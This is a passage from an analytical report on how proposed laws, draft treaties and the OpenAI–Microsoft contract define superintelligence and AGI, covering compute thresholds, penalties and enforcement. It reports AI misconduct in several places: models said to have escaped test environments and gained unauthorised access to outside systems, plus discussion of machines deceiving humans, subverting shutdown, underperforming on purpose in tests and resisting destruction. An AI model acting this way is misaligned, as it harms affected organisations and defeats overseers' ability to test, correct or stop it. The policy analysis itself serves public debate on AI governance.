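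### The banned precursors

The bill also covers warning signs, because a ban might come too late once a superintelligence has been built. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan writes that the bill's summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban.

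The precursors are more concrete than "most domains", and an official could test a machine for each of them this year, but the tests could also catch many machines that have little to do with the danger the precursors are meant to signal. Poker programs deceive humans whenever they bluff. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections changes how it sorts their mail, and a chess engine that trains by playing against itself repeatedly adjusts how it evaluates positions. If "modify its own functions" covers these changes, the ban covers a great deal of ordinary machine learning. If the phrase covers only changes that make a machine harder to control, the official still has to judge how controllable the machine is, and the precursor saves little work.

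Casar has a narrower idea of self-modification. On a press call reported by Common Dreams, he said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear, since each new version might be harder for people to understand than the last. The phrase "without human input" would still be a problem, because an engineer who approves each new version with one click has provided some input but hardly any supervision.

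The weapons precursor is hard to test for because help with weapons is a matter of degree. A good chemistry textbook or a search engine gives some help to someone designing a chemical weapon. The test would need a baseline, such as what a trained person could do with the internet but without the model, and a threshold for how much extra help is too much.

Sanders and Casar's bill treats machines with dangerous capabilities differently from superintelligence. The new agency would supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, after which the machine could be kept. A superintelligence would have to be destroyed, presumably because the objection is to its general ability. Here the bill comes close to forbidding a machine for what it is. A 3 September press statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders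 Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, was less careful, describing a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" as well as those that surpass human intelligence.

### A pause set by computing power

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines in a completely different way. Stan reports that "advanced" means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), a total some developers had already passed by the end of 2023. S. 2938 sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26.

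A company can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it, so it knows in advance whether the pause applies. But the number of operations doesn't measure ability, so the pause would also stop a large model that performed badly at every task. The permanent ban covers systems that exceed humans in most domains, which is much closer to what people are worried about, but it sets no numerical threshold. A developer cannot know before training whether a new system will meet that description, and may still be unsure for months afterwards.

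The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving its posts empty, even if that president wanted faster development. A secretary who favored faster development could write minimal rules and end the pause within a few weeks. Its length would depend on who ran the department and how much money Congress gave it, which have little to do with whether the machines had become safer.

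Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call reports that he is enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Most existing medical AI, such as software that reads scans, needs far less computing than the threshold. But a large general-purpose model would be subject to the pause even if scientists also used it for medical research, because the threshold applies regardless of purpose.

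### The department as judge

Sanders and Casar's bill names a means of detecting a breach, which Schwab and colleagues found missing from most absolute bans on AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before releasing a system to the public. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would also need a charter, a licence to operate that the department could withhold.

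Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect powerful models before release and order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. In effect, officials would decide what "most domains" means each time they approved or refused a system, and the courts would hear the disputes.

An advantage of leaving the tests out of the statute is that they go out of date quickly, and a department can replace them without waiting for Congress. But the secretary would be a member of the president's cabinet, so one administration could classify a system as superintelligent and the next could approve it without any change in the law. An advisory board might make such a reversal embarrassing, but its advice would not bind the secretary.

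The duty to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence is stranger, because it would arise only if somebody had already built one. By the bill's definition, that machine might be able to disempower humanity, so it might also be able to stop officials from destroying it. This power is more practical against a system that is caught early, or one that qualifies only because it is slightly better than people at most tasks.

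### Twenty years in prison

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it doing business. The same penalties would apply to attempts to get around the rules. The state could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

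The comparison to nuclear weapons is better at conveying the danger of superintelligence than at defining it. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Superintelligence has no comparable material, since it would be built with the same chips and much the same training methods as a legal model.

Severe penalties also make a vague definition harder to defend. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably argue that nobody knows how many domains there are, and the prosecutor would need a more precise standard than "most domains".

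According to Tom's Guide, the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who *recklessly* violate the law. In American criminal law, a reckless person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove only that an executive went ahead despite knowing of a serious risk that the new model would be a superintelligence, not that the executive knew it would be one. This partly solves the problem that nobody can measure a machine before building it. It also gives companies a perverse incentive not to forecast internally what their next model will be able to do, because a forecast is evidence that they knew of the risk. Requiring companies to make these forecasts and file them with the department would remove most of that incentive.

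### The bill and the four test machines

The table applies each part of the bill, and Hawley's definition, to the four test machines.

| Test machine | S. 2938 | 3 September wording | 23 September wording | Power to destroy or disempower | Pause at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chess engine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
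| Leading language-model agent | Possibly | Probably | Depends which humans and which list of domains | Unproven | Covered |
| Conscious but weak machine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless training it took enormous computing power |

The bill handles ordinary tools much better than the bans in *Erewhon* and *Dune* do. It does not ban calculators or chess engines, because its criteria include breadth as well as skill. A chess engine trained by self-play could be banned only under a literal reading of the precursor about self-modification.

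The bill's published definitions also don't mention conscious experience, so a company could legally build a million suffering machines as long as none was intelligent enough to fall under the ban. This is not an oversight if the law is only about safety and control. But a voter who supports the bill because they find the idea of a machine mind repellent would get a ban only on highly intelligent ones.

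The only real disagreement is about the language-model agent. The pause clearly covers it, but the permanent ban covers it only on some readings. Companies also run many copies of an agent at once, and none of the definitions settles whether a thousand copies working together are one "system", although the group might be able to do things that a single copy could not.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

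The bill's second wording largely answers the objection that the first one banned AGI. The sponsors say they are concerned about machines that people cannot control, and a human-level machine is not obviously one of those. But an AGI that can do AI research might soon produce something better than itself, so a ban that permits AGI relies heavily on the provisions on precursors and on the department to prevent that.

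A deeper difficulty is proving that a machine can disempower humanity, because the only conclusive evidence would be that it had already done so, when it would be too late for a court to act. Anyone enforcing this part of the definition would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking or planning a long operation in a simulation. Failure in such tests would prove little, because the testers might not have found the best way to use the machine, or the machine might have underperformed on purpose.

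Sanders's office cites incidents disclosed by three AI companies. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Meta reported a similar case after a configuration mistake. These cases support the sponsors' claim that companies are losing control of some systems during tests, but they are much weaker evidence that any of those systems could overthrow a government. They also show that the tests can themselves do harm, which is a problem for the reply that systems should be tested first.

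Some people who worry about superintelligence do not support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not describe that approach in the statement, but three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether a domestic law or a treaty should come first.

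Others make that point about China directly, arguing that if the United States stops and China continues, superintelligence will be built anyway and America will not control it. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make international agreements and export controls official policy. But as drafted, the bill would start the American pause at once, without requiring any other country to join. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause for this reason. He criticized the voluntary commitments they offer instead, which depend on each company's own tolerance for risk, and said this "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office makes a similar complaint about the companies' earlier promises to stop.

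Some employees of those companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support counts against the claim that only people ignorant of the technology would want such a law, but it does not make the definition any clearer.

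### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Common Dreams quotes his reason: "The word 'artificial' makes intelligence fake." He also promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Common Dreams concluded from his remarks that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning.

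The president's instruction would have little effect on the bill as law. A statute's own definitions apply whatever terms officials use elsewhere, and a speech cannot amend the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

The renaming could do more damage outside the statute. The government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including spam filters. A voter who hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence may reasonably think the ban covers them, and a poll about the ban will mix answers about all AI with answers about superintelligence as the bill defines it. The bill would also have the new department work with the State Department on treaties against superintelligence. American diplomats would be trying to ban something whose name differs only by a space from their own government's term for all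 AI. They could manage with a careful definition, but they would have to explain it repeatedly.

Trump's usage also leaves the sponsors without a convenient word for the machines that worry them. In the same speech, according to Roll Call, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This is a remark about economic competition if the word covers all AI, even spam filters, but on the older meaning the machine might end up in control instead of whoever built it.

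### The bill in Congress

Tom's Guide reports that the bill is still in committee. It is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. Hawley's bill has the advantage of a Republican sponsor, but it has had no recorded action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate commerce committee.

Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make the ban a top priority if they win both houses in the November 2026 elections. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress if the present one does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, and they could then rewrite the definition a third time. If the new Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

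## Draft treaties and limits on computing power

A ban in one country leaves developers in every other country free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, written for the United States and China first and other states later. The treaty relies mainly on counting arithmetic operations and computer chips, so officials rarely have to decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

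*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that takes this approach, sets two limits on computing power. States agree not to develop AI beyond the Moratorium Threshold, and crossing the Danger Threshold triggers regulation.

### A definition that officials seldom apply

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to attempt either. Article II defines it as any AI so far above human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This resembles the second half of Sanders and Casar's definition, and it is just as hard to prove in advance that an AI meets it. The paper's introduction instead defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which would exclude a narrower but equally dangerous machine.

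Neither definition matters much in practice, because of a clause in Article II. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation, officials must assume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence. Article I forbids trying, so such a run breaks the central ban whatever the developer intended and however weak the resulting machine is.

Lawyers call this a presumption, a rule that treats proof of one fact as proof of another. The accused can rebut many presumptions with evidence. A state accused under this draft can dispute the facts, but the draft has no procedure for showing that an oversized run had an innocent purpose. A university that trained an oversized model of proteins without permission would be presumed to be building a superintelligence. Article XII allows states to respond to attempts at superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a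 last resort, military strikes on the facilities. The university's main protection would be the requirement that any response be necessary and proportionate.

The definition of superintelligence still matters for a machine that stays within the limits, perhaps because somebody has found a way to build it with much less computing power. Article I covers superintelligence created "by any means", so the machine would be illegal if it were superintelligent, but officials would again have to prove what it could do.

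The draft's definition of AI is also loose. Scher and colleagues adapted it from an American whistleblower bill and admit that it may be too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers. This is mostly harmless because training a spellchecker takes far less computing power than the draft's numerical limits allow.

### How to count training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustment takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate of the floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run:

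training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches only 10^24 FLOP on the same text.

The estimate works well for real models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.3 × 10^24, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25.

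The next table sets the draft's three limits beside the main thresholds in existing law.

| Limit in FLOP | Where it applies | What happens above it | Examples above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve the training run | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, for further training of an existing model | Prohibition | Probably the extra training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 |
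| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Prohibition | DeepSeek-V3; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | GPT-4; Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | Safety and transparency duties | xAI's Grok 3, according to outside estimates |

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4. The largest training-compute totals are outsiders' guesses, because many companies no longer publish them.

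### What the draft agreement limits

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need no permission. To get approval, the developer must hand over all the code, give officials supervised access to the data and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. An approved run may use only methods on an approved list, and officials can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

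Post-training means any training after a model's initial training on a large body of data, and its limit is lower, at 10^23. All further training of models that existed before the treaty counts as post-training. Governments cannot recall the many powerful models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them substantially. The draft leaves open whether officials should add up successive runs on the same model. If they don't, a developer could do a lot of training without telling anyone by splitting it into runs of just under 10^22.

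The limit on chips exists to make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. An H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so secret training at the larger scale would be slow on a legal cluster. Their figures also imply that the same cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days, so the rule on chips protects that limit much less well.

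The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the treaty, would track new chips from the factory and check how owners use them. It could also propose changes to the training limits, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, its director-general could change any of these immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If the technical body found that models trained with 10^23 FLOP had become dangerous, it could lower the limit for thirty days, but either government could then restore the old limit by vetoing the change.

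The numerical limits would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less computing power. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across scattered computers. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

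This requires officials to make the kind of judgement that the numerical limits were meant to avoid. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that mainly tested it on translation. An official reviewing that paper before publication could easily have classed it as research on a specific application.

The draft would treat the four test machines very differently from how the American bill would. It would not restrict the calculator or most chess engines. But "training run" includes self-play, so an engine that practised against itself for long enough would need approval from both the American and Chinese governments. Companies could, under supervision, keep running a leading language-model agent they had already trained, but they could not train another on that scale. The conscious but weak machine would be legal as long as its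 training used little computing power.

### The treaty published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* closely resembles the MIRI draft. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and has the same definition of superintelligence, the same presumption and the same three limits on training. It also lets owners keep 16 H100s unmonitored, which a note to the book's *Article II* describes as twice the limit the book calls clearly safe.

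The two texts differ mainly in who makes decisions. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency, governed by a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have seats, and other states elect the remaining ten members. Most decisions need only a majority, so the council could lower the training limit against the wishes of the United States or China. The MIRI draft gives each of them a veto, which makes it easier to imagine either signing but also lets each block tighter limits that would hurt its own companies.

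The approval procedure is also more lenient in the book. Under *Article IV*, a developer may start a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The MIRI draft requires written permission. The book's council can exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote, while in the MIRI draft the technical body can grant these exemptions unless the United States or China objects.

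The book is stricter on research than the MIRI draft. Its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that makes them more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, with no exemption for specific applications. A historian of computing who revived a rule-based program from the 1970s and improved it might need clearance. The MIRI draft covers much less work that is harmless, but it requires officials to judge whether each project "would materially advance toward ASI".

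### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model comparably powerful.

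California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The laws require developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but neither bans a model for exceeding the threshold. California places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

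As with Senator Hawley's bill, misclassifying a model under these laws does little harm. If a European developer's large model turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted money on tests and paperwork, and it had a chance to object beforehand. Under the MIRI draft, the same developer could not have trained the model without a special exemption. Sanders and Casar's bill falls between the two, since it uses the European figure of 10^25 to trigger a pause.

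### How long a fixed limit lasts

A limit on FLOP restricts capability only as long as a given number of operations buys roughly the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level fall by a factor of three each year, as researchers improve their methods and data. If this gain continues at a constant factor *g*, then after *t* years a run at the limit *L* will do the work of an earlier run of size

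*L* × *g*^*t*

With *g* at 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run of 10^25 after 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. After 4.2 years it would match one of 10^26. If a government adopted the draft's limit and never changed it, then in just over two years a legal training run could produce a model as good as one that had needed ten times the limit.

The estimate is an average over many past models, and future progress could be slower or faster. The tenfold loss would take 3.3 years if the yearly gain were twofold, and 1.4 years if it were fivefold. Progress can also be abrupt. In the same study, the transformer alone accounts for a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

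Officials could respond by lowering the limit. To hold capability constant with a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single chip after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so one or two years later the rule would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

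### Capability that training compute misses

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another using little computing power. An engineer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a weaker model on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to improve several smaller models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, training the 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a sixth of the amount that requires approval under the MIRI draft. In DeepSeek's own tests, that model beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on several benchmarks.

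The draft counts only the operations that change a model's parameters, so the computing R1 used to generate the examples would not count towards the smaller model's total. A recital of the EU AI Act does count the computing used to generate artificial training data. The New York legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That version still would not have covered a run as cheap as DeepSeek's.

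Developers can also use more computing power when they run a model. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better if it can write more. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens. This computation doesn't change the parameters or count towards a training limit, so an owner could let an old model write a hundred times as many steps without adding to its training total.

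Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness. The draft has officials test models for unexpected improvements, including from better prompting, but it mainly tries to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Once a model can do dangerous work, such as AI research, governments would have to control how people run it, which is much more invasive. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have that ability. Companies have since released much stronger models, so governments would need to check this again before adopting the draft's limits.

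The draft's limit can also be too strict for narrow scientific models. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained its Evo 2 model on DNA sequences. Training the model's 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, over twice the draft's limit. Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation or plan how to seize power. The technical body could exempt such models, but it would have to judge each one, and a DNA model may still be dangerous because it might help someone design a virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, avoided a single threshold that would have been too low for most models or too high for biological ones. It required reports on most models above 10^26 FLOP and on models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23 FLOP.

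### The case for using compute anyway

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they accept computing power as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit at 10^24, below the level at which they expect danger, to leave room for error. They also cite arms-control treaties that used simple numbers to avoid arguments, such as the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

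The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of their precedents, is less encouraging. It limited the size of warships, and several navies responded by building cruisers right up to the limit of 10,000 tons. AI companies could likewise plan training runs that fall just below a computing limit. But the limit can still be useful if they do, since a fleet of cruisers at the limit was weaker than the battleships the treaty prevented.

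Computing power is also unusually easy to check. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit is 16 chips, far below that level, so they rely on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers as well as satellites.

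Critics say that better methods will overtake any fixed limit. Supporters reply that the technical body can lower the limits and that the treaty will slow the research. But lower limits are harder to check, because each cut makes the forbidden clusters smaller and easier to hide, and within a few years inspectors would be looking for single chips. The agreement can last for the decades its drafters may need only if the research ban greatly slows the yearly gain in efficiency. If methods became 1.1 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times, for example, a tenfold gain would take 24 years.

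The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, since a new training method may need only a few people and modest computers. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the leading models. Governments could interview them, monitor their employment and protect those who report violations. This is plausible for large projects in well-known companies, but less so for a mathematician who has a good idea at home. The wider field is also big, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

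Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison favours the treaty only if superintelligence is likely without it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is remote would see the treaty as a definite loss of scientific freedom to guard against a speculative danger.

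### Restricting buildings

Sanders had tried another approach six months before his bill on superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a US Senate bill whose draft text dates from 24 March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Its findings quote a 2023 open letter that warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but the ban itself is about electricity and cooling.

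Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and is also built either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. An inspector can check these criteria without judging what counts as intelligence. But an alternative test covers any site used to develop or operate "artificial intelligence models at scale". The bill defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "at scale", so a company with a small server room could not be sure whether it had to stop building. Congress could fix this by deleting the alternative test, but then a developer could avoid the moratorium by using several 19-megawatt sites.

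The physical test also covers too much. It would apply to a new liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting, or a large Bitcoin mine with the same kind of cooling, though neither involves AI. Yet it would still allow powerful models to be trained. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site just under 20 megawatts could hold about 14,000 of them. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. Existing data centres could also keep training models, as long as their owners did not upgrade them.

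The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. According to the bill's summary, *Section by Section*, the government would have to approve AI products before release, and workers would have to share in the wealth that AI creates. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and would have to use union labour. Only the condition on product approval has much to do with dangerous machines. A company could meet all the others and still build a superintelligence in a new data centre, unless the officials approving its products refused.

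## The OpenAI and Microsoft contract clause on artificial general intelligence

The draft treaties and the bills in Congress are still proposals, so nobody has had to classify a real machine under them. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came closer to having to do so, because for nearly seven years some or all of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on OpenAI not having reached AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft could sell the tools that OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself.

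### How the clause worked

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the clause presumably let it take Microsoft's investment without promising Microsoft the rights to AGI.

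The contract also restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The companies never published this term, but when they revised the contract in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". It is harder to tell whether a company is pursuing AGI than whether it has AGI, because almost any improvement to a general-purpose model could count as a step towards it, including work Microsoft needed for its ordinary products.

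### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system has to be good at many kinds of work and able to do them without someone directing each step.

The word "most" is ambiguous here, as it is in Sanders and Casar's bill. Economists could measure work by hours, wages, tasks or occupations, and a machine that replaced only highly paid office workers would be much closer to AGI by wages than by hours. The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, a program that cannot cook, nurse or lay bricks may never qualify, but if it doesn't, a program could qualify while people still did most of the world's work.

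The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Companies used to employ people called computers to do sums that a pocket calculator now does for almost nothing. AI could take over much of today's paid work in the same way and still never outperform humans at most of the work that people still pay well for.

OpenAI's board had the sole power to declare AGI until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI also had a great deal to gain from declaring it. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that an early declaration would have given the company back control of its intellectual property, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to slow the process down.

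### One hundred billion dollars of profit

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a more exact definition, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage that Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to the documents. Neither company has published the agreement.

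This definition makes some commercial sense. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay those returns in full. Profit is also easier to measure than general intelligence, for which there is no agreed method.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Apple makes roughly $100 billion a year, mostly from phones, and OpenAI could in principle earn as much from a good search engine with enough advertising. A company with a machine that outperformed everyone at everything might earn far less if competitors had one too and drove down the price.

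The phrase "the ability to generate" also makes the test less exact than it looks, because OpenAI could have met it with systems capable of earning the money, even if they had not yet earned it. In a dispute, OpenAI could have produced an optimistic sales forecast and Microsoft a pessimistic one, and a court would have had to decide whether a machine was AGI by choosing between the two forecasts.

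### The expert panel

By 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and needed Microsoft's approval. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, it could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not finished by the end of the year. The new agreement of 28 October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

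The agreement also changed what would follow from AGI:

| Term | Under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Last until 2032, even for models built after AGI |
| Exclusivity of those rights, and of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud | Ends at AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI |
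| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI using OpenAI's technology | Subject to a limit on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI |

Microsoft now had much less to lose than under the original clause, but a lot of money would still have depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On revenue of $30 billion a year, for example, a verdict one year earlier would have cost Microsoft $6 billion.

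The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would consider. An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot apply a definition that its members interpret differently. The choice of members could easily have decided the result, because a panel of economists might want evidence about jobs, while one of psychologists might want to run memory tests.

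The panel also had no announced power to begin an inquiry. If OpenAI had built AGI but not declared it, perhaps to avoid new regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify. For Microsoft's own research, the two companies used computing power as a proxy, which treaty drafters also favour. They set the limit well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day and did not publish the figure.

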